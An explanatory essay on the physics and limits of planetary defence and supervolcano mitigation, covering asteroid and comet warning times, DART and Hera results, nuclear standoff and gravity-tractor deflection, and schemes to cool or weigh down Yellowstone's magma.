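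Repeated close encounters with planets make an asteroid's orbit chaotic, because each one multiplies the error in its predicted position. For asteroids that often pass near planets, reliable prediction can end after about a century, and neither more computing power nor much better measurements would extend it by much. Orbits with fewer close encounters are predictable for much longer. For example, astronomers can already calculate a small chance that the asteroid 1950 DA will hit the Earth in 2880.

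I don't think chaos is a serious obstacle to defence, because astronomers who keep measuring an asteroid can keep forecasting its path decades ahead, which is probably long enough to act. The exception is an asteroid that goes through a keyhole and returns soon afterwards. If Apophis had been on course to go through its keyhole, it would have returned seven years later.

### Comets that arrive with little warning

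Long-period comets take more than 200 years to orbit the Sun, and often many thousands, so most of them have not come near the Earth since people began keeping records. They cause only a small share of impacts, but they arrive fast and with little warning. Astronomers discovered the comet Siding Spring in January 2013, and it passed within about 140,000 kilometres of Mars 21 months later.

A comet falling from far away takes about 0.075 × r^(3/2) years to reach the inner solar system from a distance of r astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun). The trip takes about ten months from 5 AU (roughly Jupiter's distance), 2.4 years from 10 AU and 6.7 years from 20 AU.

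Detecting comets farther out would give more warning, but a bare comet nucleus fades with the fourth power of its distance from the Sun. Doubling the warning time means detecting it at 1.6 times the distance, where it looks about six times fainter. Detecting it against the glow of the sky then requires a mirror about six times as wide or forty times the exposure. To double Rubin's warning time, a survey would need a telescope with a mirror about 50 metres across, or some forty Rubin telescopes working together. Gas and dust make many comets brighter than a bare nucleus, so the real requirement may be lower.

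JWST is sensitive enough to detect very distant comets, but its field of view is tiny. At the exposure length that de Wit and colleagues used, it would take around 2,000 years to cover the whole sky once. It is excellent for tracking comets that have already been discovered.

Faster analysis would occasionally help here too. In 2021 two astronomers announced a comet, Bernardinelli-Bernstein, found in archived images. The earliest images dated from 2014, when the comet was about 29 AU away. It will come closest to the Sun in 2031, still beyond Saturn's orbit. Searching the images as they were taken might have added several years to the ten years of notice. But the comet's nucleus is over 100 kilometres across, and a comet with a nucleus one kilometre wide would have been far too faint to detect at that distance.

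### The limiting factor for each class

Surveys have found nearly all asteroids over a kilometre across, and finding the last fifty or so is mainly a matter of waiting for them to come into view. For asteroids between 140 metres and a kilometre, the limit has been telescopes. Once Rubin and NEO Surveyor are both running, the limit will increasingly be the years they need to finish the search.

For asteroids around 50 metres across, materials will probably remain the limit for longer, because these asteroids are so faint that telescopes can detect them only when they are close to Earth. According to ESA (2026), astronomers had discovered only 12 asteroids before impact by July 2026, typically just hours ahead. Those in *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (2025) were all between half a metre and ten metres across. A few days' warning would be too little to deflect a 50-metre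 asteroid but could be enough to evacuate a city.

Time is the limiting factor for long-period comets. Larger telescopes could extend the warning from months to several years, but someone would have to build them before the comet came into range. A superintelligence that started designing such a telescope after the comet's discovery would be too late to gain any extra warning.

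## What does it take to push an asteroid off course?

An asteroid hits the Earth only if both reach the same place at the same time. The Earth travels its own diameter in about seven minutes, so an asteroid that arrives ten minutes early or late will usually miss.

### Why a small push grows

Take an asteroid on a circular orbit with speed v, and speed it up by a small amount Δv in the direction it is already moving. The added energy lifts it onto a slightly larger orbit, whose average distance from the Sun is greater by a fraction 2Δv/v. By Kepler's third law, the orbital period grows with the 3/2 power of that distance, so it lengthens by a fraction 3Δv/v. After a time t the asteroid is running late by 3tΔv/v. Multiplying the delay by the speed v gives the distance between the asteroid and the place where it would have been:

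shift ≈ 3 × Δv × t.

Oddly, pushing an asteroid forward makes it arrive late and pushing it backward makes it arrive early, but either can make it miss Earth. Changing its speed by one centimetre per second shifts it by about 19,000 kilometres over twenty years, three times the change in speed multiplied by the time.

The formula gives a Δv of 0.67 centimetres per second for shifting an asteroid by one Earth radius (6,371 kilometres) in ten years (3.16 × 10^8 seconds), and 6.7 centimetres per second for doing so in one year. The time t runs from the push to the impact, so any years engineers spend building and flying the spacecraft must be subtracted from the warning time.

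### How heavy the spacecraft has to be

The simplest way to push an asteroid is to crash a spacecraft into it, a method called a kinetic impactor. Rivkin and Cheng (2023), in *Planetary defense with the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) mission and prospects*, call the idea "conceptually simple": the spacecraft's momentum adds to the asteroid's and changes its orbit. For a spacecraft of mass m that hits an asteroid of mass M at a relative speed u,

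Δv = β m u / M.

The momentum enhancement factor, β, is the momentum the asteroid gains divided by the momentum the spacecraft had before impact. If the spacecraft buried itself in the asteroid without throwing out any rock, β would be 1. In practice, β is higher because the impact throws rock back the way the spacecraft came, and the recoil pushes the asteroid as exhaust pushes a rocket.

The table assumes a spherical asteroid with a density of 2,500 kilograms per cubic metre, an impact speed of 10 kilometres per second and a β of 3.

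| Asteroid diameter | Asteroid mass | Impactor mass, ten years ahead | Impactor mass, one year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 m | 3.6 million tonnes | 0.8 tonnes | 8 tonnes |
| 1 km | 1.3 billion tonnes | 300 tonnes | 3,000 tonnes |
| 10 km | 1.3 trillion tonnes | 300,000 tonnes | 3 million tonnes |

The one-kilometre asteroid has a mass of 1.31 × 10^12 kilograms, so changing its velocity by 0.67 centimetres per second requires a momentum of 8.8 × 10^9 kg m/s. Each kilogram of spacecraft supplies 3 × 10,000 = 30,000 kg m/s, so the spacecraft would need a mass of 294,000 kilograms.

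Most of the 3,194 tonnes of payload launched in 2025 only reached low Earth orbit. Escaping the Earth from there takes about another 3.2 kilometres per second, and even with efficient hydrogen engines, slightly over half the mass has to be propellant. Deflecting the one-kilometre asteroid ten years before it would hit would therefore take about a fifth of a year's launches at the 2025 rate, and deflecting the ten-kilometre one would take about 190 years' worth. With only one year left, they would take nearly two years' and 1,900 years' worth. If all the payload launched in 2025 had been devoted to impactors that struck ten years ahead, it could have deflected an asteroid about 1.7 kilometres across.

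The main constraint is a shortage of rockets, not energy. An impactor of 300,000 tonnes moving at 10 kilometres per second carries about 1.5 × 10^16 joules, which the world's energy system supplies in 13 minutes, and the asteroid's own motion provides much of the impact speed. The shortage of rockets worsens very quickly with the asteroid's size, because an asteroid ten times wider needs a thousand times the impactor mass. Ten times more lead time reduces the required mass only by a factor of ten.

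These figures are accurate to within a factor of a few. Earth's gravity widens the target, by about a third in the case of 2024 YR4. Only the part of the shift at right angles to the asteroid's approach moves it away from the Earth, and planners would also want a safety margin. But few asteroids head for the exact centre of the Earth, so many need a smaller shift.

The factor of three applies to whole orbits and can be badly wrong over less than about one orbit. Many dangerous asteroids take longer than a year to orbit the Sun, so the one-year column is less reliable than the other.

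### What DART achieved

On 26 September 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft crashed into Dimorphos, an asteroid 151 metres across that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Neither threatened the Earth. NASA chose the pair because telescopes on the ground could time Dimorphos's orbit before and after the impact. After a ten-month flight, the 579-kilogram spacecraft steered itself to the target and hit it at 6.1 kilometres per second.

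Dimorphos had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes to orbit Didymos, and the impact shortened that by 33 minutes. NASA had defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds, as Starr (2026) reports in *First Close-Up Images of Asteroid Struck by NASA Reveal a Giant Crater*. The change also exceeded researchers' nominal predictions, which ranged from about 8.8 to 17 minutes, as cited in *Light curves and colours of the ejecta from Dimorphos*. Without any recoil from debris, it would have been roughly 7 minutes, according to *Orbital period change of Dimorphos due to the DART kinetic impact*.

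Working out β took longer. Engineers knew the spacecraft's momentum, and the change in the orbit gave a Δv of 2.70 millimetres per second, but β also depends on the mass of Dimorphos, which nobody had measured. *Momentum transfer from the DART mission kinetic impact on asteroid Dimorphos* therefore gave a range for β of 2.2 to 4.9, with a value of 3.61 if the density of Dimorphos was 2,400 kilograms per cubic metre.

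Makadia, Chesley and colleagues (2026), in *Direct detection of an asteroid's heliocentric deflection*, avoided this problem by measuring how the crash had changed the pair's orbit around the Sun. They used 22 occasions when Didymos passed in front of a star, most of them recorded by volunteers, along with radar and thousands of ordinary position measurements. The pair had slowed by 11.7 micrometres per second. Dimorphos itself had changed speed over 200 times as much, and comparing the two changes shows how small a share of the pair's mass it has. Their estimates were 1,540 kilograms per cubic metre for its density, well below the earlier assumption, and 2.1 ± 0.3 for β.

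The same measurement tests the formula for the shift. NASA reports that the pair's 770-day orbital period changed by 0.15 seconds. After ten years the pair is therefore about 0.7 seconds early, or about 24 kilometres at its speed near the Earth's orbit. The formula gives only 11 kilometres. Most of the difference arises because the orbit is elongated and DART struck when the pair was close to the Sun and moving fast, which is when a given push changes the orbit most.

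Song, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact*, used a different method and found nearly the same β, 2.13 ± 0.19. They simulated the flying debris and adjusted the simulation until it matched images from the Hubble telescope and from LICIACube, a small Italian spacecraft that flew past minutes after the crash. In their representative solution, debris faster than one metre per second made up only 4% of the ejected mass but supplied 71% of the extra push. In the same solution, particles less than 3 centimetres in radius made up 96% of the area that scattered light but supplied only 59% of the extra push, so the brightness of the plume is a poor measure of how well a deflection has worked.

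The recoil may also not point in a useful direction. *High-Speed Boulders and the Debris Field in DART Ejecta* (2025) estimates that 96% of the fast boulders' momentum pointed south, across Dimorphos's path, and that these boulders contributed about 9% of the momentum that changed the orbital period. The momentum figures could be off by a factor of two or three because the boulders' sizes are uncertain.

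If β is 2.1 instead of 3, every impactor mass in the table rises by about 40%. DART was far too light for an emergency of this kind. A lone asteroid given the same 2.70 millimetres per second would take 25 years to shift by one Earth radius.

### What Hera found

The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft began close operations at Didymos on 4 November 2026, according to the Hera Mission website. Scientists had disagreed about whether DART had left a crater, changed Dimorphos's shape or done neither. Simulations from 2024 had suggested that the impact might have rearranged the rubble without leaving a distinct crater.

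The first images showed a crater that spans the asteroid's entire width and has flattened one face. YubaNet's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026), which carries ESA's announcement, says the boulder fields elsewhere look the same as in DART's pictures. Dimorphos used to keep the same face towards Didymos but now tumbles chaotically. Hundreds of boulders are orbiting the pair, which nobody had expected. The planetary scientist Naomi Murdoch told reporters that they range from the size of a football to that of a washing machine, according to Astronomy Now's *NASA's spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA's Hera reveals* (2026).

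A crater as wide as its asteroid is hard to reconcile with the models. *Ejecta fate and deposition in the Didymos-Dimorphos system after the DART impact* (2026) notes that the standard formula for ejected debris assumes a flat surface, which describes Dimorphos poorly. Song and colleagues allowed for a curved surface, but their simulations still implied an initial cavity only 64 to 96 metres across. The crater Hera observed looks wider, though the comparison is loose because a crater's final rim can lie well outside the initial cavity.

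Hera has yet to measure Dimorphos's mass directly. That measurement will test the density of about 1,435 kilograms per cubic metre that Song and colleagues predict, and will give a firmer value for β. Greenwood reports in *First Images Reveal Results of NASA's Asteroid-Smashing Mission* that Hera is due to release two shoebox-sized satellites, Juventas and Milani, in January 2027. Juventas will probe the interior with low-frequency radar, then land and measure the local gravity. Debris from the DART impact has fallen back onto the surface, so Hera will measure a gravity field that the impact has already altered, a complication that *Post-DART impact ejecta re-accumulation on Dimorphos and implications for Hera gravity measurements* (2026) examines.

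### When a push becomes a breakup

Dimorphos is a rubble pile, a heap of rocks held together by their own weak gravity. Many asteroids of its size are probably similar. A hard enough push would break such an asteroid apart, and a few large pieces could stay on course for Earth.

One way to judge the danger is to compare the required Δv with the asteroid's escape speed, the speed at which a loose rock leaves the surface for good. For a 140-metre asteroid of the density assumed above, the escape speed is about 8 centimetres per second. The required Δv is 8% of that with ten years to go, which is probably safe, but 81% with one year to go.

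The energy of the impact also suggests that a hard push could break the asteroid apart. DART delivered about 4 joules for each kilogram of Dimorphos, enough to make a crater stretching from one side to the other. An eight-tonne impactor that hit a 140-metre asteroid at 10 kilometres per second would deliver about 112 joules per kilogram. Planners could split the push among several smaller spacecraft, but each one after the first would hit an asteroid that was already cracked and surrounded by debris. Large asteroids are harder to break up because their gravity is stronger. The escape speed of a ten-kilometre asteroid is about 6 metres per second, nearly a hundred times the change in speed needed to deflect it one year before impact.

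### Nuclear standoff

If an impactor would be too heavy to launch, the only existing alternative is a nuclear explosion. Most researchers prefer the version called standoff, in which the device explodes some distance above the surface. Space has no air to carry a blast wave, so the explosion acts mainly through X-rays. A very thin layer of surface rock absorbs them, turns to vapour and flies off at several kilometres per second, and the recoil pushes the asteroid the other way. Because the push is spread over much of one side, the asteroid is less likely to break up than if the device exploded on or under the surface.

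A one-megaton nuclear device releases 4.2 × 10^15 joules, and engineers have built such devices with a mass of about a tonne. Most of the energy is lost. If the device explodes 0.4 asteroid radii above the surface, only about a seventh of its X-rays reach the rock, and the hot vapour they produce radiates part of that energy back into space. Vapour that leaves at speed w with kinetic energy E carries a momentum of 2E/w. If just 2% of the device's energy ends up as motion of vapour at 5 kilometres per second, the asteroid gains about 3.3 × 10^10 kg m/s, over a thousand times what a one-tonne impactor gives it.

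On these assumptions, a single device used ten years before impact would give the one-kilometre asteroid nearly four times the push needed. The ten-kilometre asteroid would take about 260 devices instead of 300,000 tonnes of impactor. The 2% is a round guess, and the true figure depends on the device, the height of the detonation and the rock, but even if it were wrong by a factor of ten, the nuclear option would still be far lighter than the impactors.

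Nobody has tried to deflect an asteroid with X-rays. *Simulation of asteroid deflection with a megajoule-class X-ray pulse* (2024), by Nathan Moore and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, describes the closest experiment. They fired intense bursts of X-rays from Sandia's Z machine at pieces of quartz and fused silica about 12 millimetres wide. A thin foil held each piece in a vacuum. The X-rays vaporised the foil, leaving the piece floating free, and then vaporised its surface, which pushed the rest away at about 70 metres per second. The researchers calculated that the method could scale up to asteroids around four kilometres across. That is a long way to extrapolate from a small solid sample, and an asteroid made of mixed rubble with gaps in it may respond differently.

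Simulations fill some of this gap. In *X-ray Energy Deposition Model for Simulating Asteroid Response to a Nuclear Planetary Defense Mitigation Mission* (2023), Mary Burkey and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory modelled how deep a nuclear explosion's X-rays reach into an asteroid and how much energy stays in the rock, so that other researchers can use the results as a starting point for their own simulations.

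If time is very short, planners might choose to break the asteroid up deliberately, which can work for a small asteroid if the breakup is thorough. Fragments that fly apart at 10 metres per second spread over about 50,000 kilometres in two months, several times the Earth's width. In *Late-time small body disruptions for planetary defense* (2021), Patrick King and colleagues simulated a one-megaton explosion at a 100-metre asteroid. At least 99.9% of the asteroid's mass missed the Earth when the explosion came two months before the impact date. Larger asteroids needed more time, and more of their mass still hit the Earth. Treaties on nuclear explosions in space are a separate obstacle.

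### Gravity tractors and other slow pushes

A gravity tractor is a spacecraft that hovers beside an asteroid for years and tows it by gravity alone. The astronauts Edward Lu and Stanley Love proposed the idea in 2005. The spacecraft's engines point slightly outwards so that the exhaust misses the asteroid. The asteroid accelerates at Gm/d², where G is the gravitational constant, m the mass of the spacecraft and d its distance from the asteroid's centre.

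A steady acceleration a shifts an asteroid by about 3at²/2 after time t. The gravity of a 20-tonne spacecraft hovering one asteroid radius above the surface would therefore take about 8 years to move a 140-metre asteroid by one Earth radius. The same shift would take 57 years for a one-kilometre asteroid and 570 years for a ten-kilometre one. Doubling the spacecraft mass would shorten these times only by a factor of 1.4.

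A gravity tractor is slow, but it works on any kind of surface, can't break the asteroid up and is easy to adjust. *Optimal Solutions to Deflect Earth Crossing Objects Using Laser* (2025) notes that impacts and nuclear explosions may not control the new orbit precisely, and studies another way to apply a continuous force, using lasers to vaporise rock a little at a time. A tractor might be most useful for small corrections after a spacecraft has hit the asteroid, for example to keep it out of a gravitational keyhole.

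### What better planning could save

A superintelligence could help with trajectory design. The impactor mass required is inversely proportional to the speed at impact, so a route that reaches the asteroid at 20 kilometres per second would halve every mass in the table. The Didymos result suggests that striking near the asteroid's closest point to the Sun can bring a similar gain. Mission designers already search for such routes, and a better search might find a few more.

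Predicting β is harder. A planner who knows nothing about the asteroid has to allow for a β close to 1, and so sends three times as much mass as one who can count on a β of 3. The uncertainty comes from the asteroid's mass, strength and structure, which a scout spacecraft can measure if there is time to send one. Computing power isn't the limit, since one run of the model that Song and colleagues used, with about a million particles, took roughly two hours on a 32-core processor. Even a perfect prediction would reduce the impactor's mass only by a factor of a few, whereas the impactor for a ten-kilometre asteroid is over 300,000 times heavier than the one for a 140-metre asteroid.

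Planning could save much more by making the work faster. Suppose astronomers find a one-kilometre asteroid twelve years before impact, and the spacecraft take four years to build and two to fly. That leaves six years for the deflection to grow, so the impactors need a total mass of about 490 tonnes. If a superintelligence cut the building time to one year, they would need about 330 tonnes. With only seven years of warning, saving the same three years would cut the mass from about 2,900 tonnes to about 740. Faster work therefore saves the most mass when the warning is short, unless the flight alone would take all the remaining time.

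A superintelligence can shorten the flight somewhat with a better route or a bigger rocket, but the spacecraft still has to cross the distance. If a ten-kilometre comet were discovered a year before impact and the flight took eight months, the deflection would have at most four months to build up. The simple formula is unreliable over so short a time, but it puts the requirement at about 8,000 one-megaton devices, all ready to launch on the day of the discovery.

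## Can a supervolcanic eruption be prevented?

Nobody knows of a way to prevent a supervolcanic eruption with relatively little energy, whereas a spacecraft can deflect an asteroid with a tiny fraction of the asteroid's own energy. Engineers would have to change a body of hot rock that lies kilometres underground and can be as wide as Luxembourg. The Geological Society's *Super eruptions* concluded that no technical fix existed.

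### How a magma reservoir comes to erupt

Large magma reservoirs are mostly a mush of packed crystals, with melt (liquid rock) in the gaps between them. If crystals take up more than roughly half the volume, they lock together and the mush can hardly flow. A reservoir therefore needs a high fraction of melt, at least in one large region, before it can erupt.

Hot basalt, a runnier magma from deeper down, can rise under a mush and melt part of it, which raises the melt fraction, according to the geophysics consortium EarthScope. The new melt then seeps upwards and collects near the top of the reservoir.

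An eruption also needs pressure, and much of it comes from gas, mainly water vapour. Rhyolite, the sticky, silica-rich magma behind most supereruptions, can dissolve a percentage of water by weight of roughly

s ≈ 0.41 × √P,

where P is the pressure in megapascals (one megapascal is about ten atmospheres). Four kilometres down, the weight of the rock produces about 100 megapascals, so the magma can hold about 4% water. At the surface it can hold about 0.1%. A cubic metre of magma that rose all the way up would release some 90 kilograms of steam, enough to fill over 400 cubic metres.

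Magma can also release gas without rising. As it cools, it forms crystals that contain almost no water, so the remaining melt becomes richer in water until bubbles appear, which volcanologists call second boiling. *An upper-crust lid over the Long Valley magma chamber* reports seismic evidence for this under a caldera in California, where old bedrock seems to trap the released fluids, making the ground swell. Trying to freeze a magma reservoir can therefore raise its pressure.

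The roof of a magma chamber fails when the magma's pressure exceeds the pressure from the overlying rock by more than the rock's strength, typically several megapascals. Magma then forces open a crack and may reach the surface. *Tomographic and volcanotectonic control on the 2021–2023 Fagradalsfjall eruptions, Iceland* calculates the excess pressure needed for this at a much smaller volcano.

Most eruptions stop when the pressure drops. But the roof of a very wide magma reservoir can break along a ring of faults and sink, which squeezes out more magma and leaves a huge basin called a caldera. *The feeder system of the Toba supervolcano* describes a runaway process at Toba, in Indonesia, in which rising magma loses pressure, its hot fluids turn to gas, and the gas drives the magma up faster.

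### What lies under Yellowstone

Yellowstone, in Wyoming, has had three caldera-forming eruptions, about 2.1 million, 1.3 million and 630,000 years ago. Two recent surveys used very different methods to examine the magma there now.

*The progression of basaltic–rhyolitic melt storage at Yellowstone Caldera* (Bennington, Schultz and colleagues, 2025) used natural electromagnetic signals from lightning and solar storms to map how well the rock conducts electricity, because magma conducts much better than solid rock. It found several separate bodies of rhyolite rather than one broad pool, all with too little melt to erupt. The largest, in the north-east, is similar in volume to the smallest of Yellowstone's three big eruptions, which released about 280 cubic kilometres according to National Geographic's *Harnessing the power of Yellowstone’s supervolcano* (2022).

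The other team drove a 24-tonne truck with a vibrating plate around the park at night, and about 600 temporary seismometers recorded the echoes. Daily Montanan's *‘Customized earthquakes’ reveal how close magma is to Yellowstone’s surface* reports that the top of the magma reservoir is 3.8 kilometres down and that the boundary is less than 100 metres thick. The echoes are consistent with a top layer of about 86% crystals and 14% fluid, with the fluid made up of melt and bubbles. With so little fluid, the bubbles should rise and escape before much pressure builds. TACC's *Inside Yellowstone’s Fiery Heart* (2025) also describes the reservoir as stable and releasing gas.

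The two methods agree well enough that a supereruption at Yellowstone in the near future looks very unlikely. Both average over large volumes of rock, though, so they could miss a thin layer of nearly pure melt. Drillers elsewhere have hit magma by accident, and Cassidy, Sandberg and Mani (2023), in *The Ethics of Volcano Geoengineering*, take this as a sign that small magma bodies are very hard to detect from the surface.

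How long the calm will last is less clear. Bennington (2025) expects basalt to sustain and possibly enlarge the north-eastern reservoir over hundreds of thousands of years, while the western part cools. But past reservoirs at Yellowstone formed quickly. In *Rapid heterogeneous assembly of multiple magma reservoirs prior to Yellowstone supereruptions*, Wotzlaw, Bindeman and colleagues (2015) dated crystals from all the caldera-forming eruptions and found that the magma had spent only 1,000 to 10,000 years in the upper crust before erupting.

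### The heat budget

Suppose engineers want to freeze 1,000 cubic kilometres of magma, which has a mass of about 2.4 × 10^15 kilograms. Each kilogram releases about 300,000 joules as it crystallises and another 360,000 as it cools from around 800 °C to 500 °C, so they would have to remove about 1.6 × 10^21 joules in total. Stopping as soon as the last melt froze would reduce this by about a third.

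The heat to be removed equals only 2.7 years of the world's energy supply, and nobody would have to provide that energy, because heat flows by itself towards anything colder and can drive turbines on the way out. At 20 gigawatts, the scale of a very large geothermal project, removing the heat would take about 2,500 years. To finish in ten years, engineers would have to remove it at 5 terawatts, about a quarter of the rate at which the world uses energy.

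Yellowstone would take longer to cool than a single body of melt because its melt is spread among crystals. If 1,000 cubic kilometres of melt fills the gaps in 10,000 cubic kilometres of mush, engineers would have to cool the crystals too. Cooling all the mush by 100 degrees and freezing the melt would release about 3.6 × 10^21 joules, more than twice as much as the same volume of melt would release alone.

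### How fast heat can leave the rock

Rock conducts heat so slowly that removing it also takes time, about d²/κ for a distance d, where κ is the rock's thermal diffusivity.

If the 1,000 cubic kilometres of magma were spread over 1,000 square kilometres, it would be one kilometre thick. To cool it in about three years, engineers would need wells 20 metres apart, so that most of the magma was within about ten metres of a well. Each well would serve 400 square metres, so they would need 2.5 million wells. More generally, the number of wells is roughly the area divided by 4κt, where κ is the magma's thermal diffusivity and t is the cooling time.

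| Time allowed | Distance heat travels | Spacing of wells | Number of wells | Average heat removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 10 m | 20 m | 2.5 million | 16 terawatts |
| 100 years | 56 m | 110 m | 79,000 | 0.5 terawatts |
| 1,000 years | 180 m | 360 m | 7,900 | 0.05 terawatts |

The times are somewhat optimistic, because the farthest point in a square grid is 14 metres from a well and heat flows into a narrow hole more slowly than into a flat wall. For holes 20 centimetres wide, a fuller calculation gives about eight years for the rock to lose two-thirds of its excess heat. The heat released by crystallisation nearly doubles that, to around fifteen years.

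If each well is five kilometres deep, 2.5 million wells would require 12.5 million kilometres of drilling. Oil and gas companies drill very roughly 60,000 wells a year worldwide, so at that rate the work would take them about forty years. The rock would also be much hotter than they are used to.

Convection, in which cooled magma sinks and hot magma takes its place, could bring heat to the wells faster, but the magma next to a cold well soon freezes and insulates the well from the hotter magma beyond it. A mush with 85% crystals hardly convects.

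Fractures could help far more, because water flowing through them carries heat much faster than rock conducts it. The heat would only have to travel through rock to the nearest fracture. If fractures every 20 metres connected wells 500 metres apart, 4,000 wells could remove as much heat as 2.5 million wells without fractures.

Rock hotter than about 400 °C tends to flow slowly and close its cracks. Minerals would also crystallise from the hot fluids and quickly seal any hole, according to the United States Geological Survey's page *Can we drill into Yellowstone to stop it from erupting?* But rock shrinks and cracks as it cools, so a cracked zone might spread inwards from a well. If it advanced by a metre a year, it would cross a kilometre in a thousand years instead of 30,000. Nobody knows how fast such a zone would spread at the edge of a large magma reservoir, and the answer could change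 the number of wells needed by a factor of hundreds.

### The JPL plan to cool Yellowstone

In 2015 Brian Wilcox and three colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) wrote an internal study called *Defending Human Civilization from Supervolcanic Eruptions*. It became widely known after Wilcox mentioned it to the BBC in 2017.

As described in The New Atlantis, the design is a ring of 160 geothermal power stations around the caldera. Each station has two wells that end near the magma but not in it. Water goes down one well, heats up in the rock and comes back up the other to drive a turbine. As the rock cools, engineers build a new, smaller ring about every fifty years. The stations produce 3.5 gigawatts of electricity, though *Yellowstone Supervolcano Could Be an Energy Source. But Should It?* (Hall, 2018) gives the output as five gigawatts. Cooling the whole reservoir takes about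 50,000 years.

If about a sixth of the heat becomes electricity, generating 3.5 gigawatts removes about 20 gigawatts of heat. Over 50,000 years that comes to 3 × 10^22 joules, enough to freeze and cool about 20,000 cubic kilometres of magma. The design therefore takes twenty times longer than the 2,500 years above mainly because it cools a much larger body of rock.

The fifty-year interval also makes sense. Conduction draws heat from about 40 metres of rock in that time. A thousand steps of that size would cover 40 kilometres, somewhat more than the distance from the caldera's edge to its centre.

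The estimated cost of cooling Yellowstone seems too low. *Why A Far-Fetched NASA Idea To Cool Yellowstone's Supervolcano Would Never Work* (Rossi, 2024) reports an estimate of $3.46 billion, or about $1,000 per kilowatt of electricity. Ordinary geothermal plants cost several times as much per kilowatt, and they don't need wells ten kilometres deep. Michael Poland, the scientist in charge of the Yellowstone Volcano Observatory, told Rossi that such estimates are always too low by a factor of about 100. But even $346 billion would be a small price for preventing a supereruption if the plan worked, so the physical objections matter more.

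Poland argues in *Why can't we drill Yellowstone to stop eruptions and make power?* that the plan ignores the heat arriving from below. He compares it to cooling a pot of boiling water with drops of cold water while the burner is still on. How much this matters depends on how fast the heat arrives. Common estimates are that Yellowstone naturally loses around 5 gigawatts. If the supply from below is about the same, removing 20 gigawatts would easily outpace it, and the cooling would take about a third longer than if no heat arrived. But a large new injection of basalt could undo much of the cooling.

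Poland also told Rossi that the project would use far more water than the region has. Turning water into steam takes about 3 million joules per kilogram, so removing heat at 20 gigawatts would boil about seven tonnes a second. That is small compared with the flow of a large river, and the stations could reuse much of the water unless it leaked away through cracks. The objection is much stronger for a fast scheme, because removing 1.6 × 10^21 joules by boiling water once would take over 500 cubic kilometres, slightly more than Lake Erie holds.

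The most serious objection is that cooling could cause the eruption. Poland warns that rapid cooling or loss of pressure can make dissolved gas come out of the magma, as happens when someone opens a can of soda or puts one in the freezer. Fully freezing 1,000 cubic kilometres of magma with 4% water would release about 100 billion tonnes of steam. Even at the pressure four kilometres down, the steam would take up over 400 cubic kilometres, so it would have to escape about as fast as the magma froze.

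Wilcox said in IBTimes UK's *Nasa has a $3.5bn plan to avert the catastrophic eruption* that drilling into the top of the magma chamber could make the cap "more brittle and prone to fracture" and release gases that would otherwise stay in the magma. The plan therefore puts the stations outside the caldera, so that the cooling starts at the edges.

Critics sometimes argue both that drilling would do nothing and that it would be disastrous, and each can be true of a different reservoir. A hole drilled into a stiff mush like Yellowstone's affects only the rock around it, but in a reservoir with a lot of melt and high pressure, a small disturbance might be enough to cause an eruption. Cassidy and colleagues report that drillers have hit magma five times, in Hawaii, Iceland and Kenya, without causing an eruption. In Hawaii in 2005, the magma rose eight metres up the well. They say these cases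 are probably far from representative, and cite modelling in which drilling alone is unlikely to trigger an eruption but rapid cooling through large-scale geothermal production might.

Faster cooling is therefore more dangerous. Cooling the magma over 50,000 years gives the gas plenty of time to escape but does little to protect people in the next few thousand years. A faster scheme would be far more useful in an emergency, but it would disturb the magma most when the reservoir was closest to erupting.

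### Denkenberger and Blair's 64 interventions

Cooling is one of many possible interventions. *Interventions that may prevent or mollify supervolcanic eruptions* (Denkenberger and Blair, 2018) expands a list of five earlier proposals to 64 and assesses the feasibility and risks of 38 of them. Some would act before an eruption, by changing the magma, venting it, strengthening the rock above it, putting more weight on it, or provoking a smaller eruption. Others would act once the eruption had started, by stopping it, containing the erupted material, or disrupting the plume.

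Stopping an eruption in progress looks hopeless because of the energy involved. An eruption of 10^15 kilograms over ten days would release heat at about 10^15 watts, roughly sixty times the world's energy supply.

Venting the magma beforehand sounds more sensible, but rhyolite is extremely sticky. The flow through a hole of radius r and length L is

Q = π r⁴ ΔP / (8 μ L),

where ΔP is the excess pressure and μ the viscosity. Take a hole 30 centimetres wide and four kilometres long, with an excess pressure of 10 megapascals. Wet rhyolite has a viscosity of around 100,000 pascal-seconds, a hundred million times that of water. Only about five cubic centimetres a second would come up, even if none of it froze on the way. One hole would need six billion years to drain 1,000 cubic kilometres. A shaft ten times wider would carry 10,000 times as much, but gas bubbles could turn the magma in it to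 froth and start an uncontrolled eruption.

Venting has worked in a much easier case. In 1986, a cloud of carbon dioxide from the deep water of Lake Nyos in Cameroon suffocated 1,700 people. Engineers later lowered pipes into the lake. Once deep water began to rise through a pipe, the gas came out of solution and kept the water flowing by itself. The first demonstration used a garden hose, and by 2018 the engineers had fully degassed Nyos and a second lake, according to Cassidy and colleagues. The method depended on water flowing freely to the pipes, and melt trapped between crystals does not flow freely.

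Denkenberger and Blair think the most promising option is to add weight to the ground above the magma. Dams could hold a layer of water there, or trucks could cover the ground with soil. They estimate that either could delay an eruption by a century on average, and they consider this estimate accurate to within an order of magnitude. The work would take about one year for water and 15 years for soil.

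At Yellowstone, the soil would be about 25 centimetres deep and weigh roughly a billion tonnes across the whole caldera. It would add about 4,000 pascals of pressure. If the excess pressure in the magma builds up evenly to 10 million pascals over 600,000 years, it grows by about 1,700 pascals per century, so the soil would offset some 250 years of growth. This roughly fits their estimate.

However, the pressure may not build up evenly. The short storage times that Wotzlaw and colleagues found might suggest that most of it builds up in the last 5,000 years before an eruption. It would then grow by about 2,000 pascals a year, and the same billion tonnes of soil would delay the eruption by only two years. A wide, thin roof could also pass much of the soil's weight on to the magma, raising its pressure too.

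Denkenberger and Blair also warn that a delay could make the later eruption more intense, since magma and gas would keep accumulating. This is a minor worry for a delay of one century, which is less than 0.02% of the 600,000 years between large eruptions at Yellowstone. The extra magma should be small unless the supply had sped up. It would matter more if people kept adding soil for thousands of years without removing any heat. A delay is most useful if it gives engineers time to develop a better method.

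### How much warning a supervolcano might give

The magma spends 1,000 to 10,000 years in the upper crust before it erupts, which sets a rough upper limit on how early a warning could come. The final stage before the eruption may be much shorter. Crystals from some past supereruptions have outer rims that seem to have grown within centuries of the eruption, and in some cases within a year.

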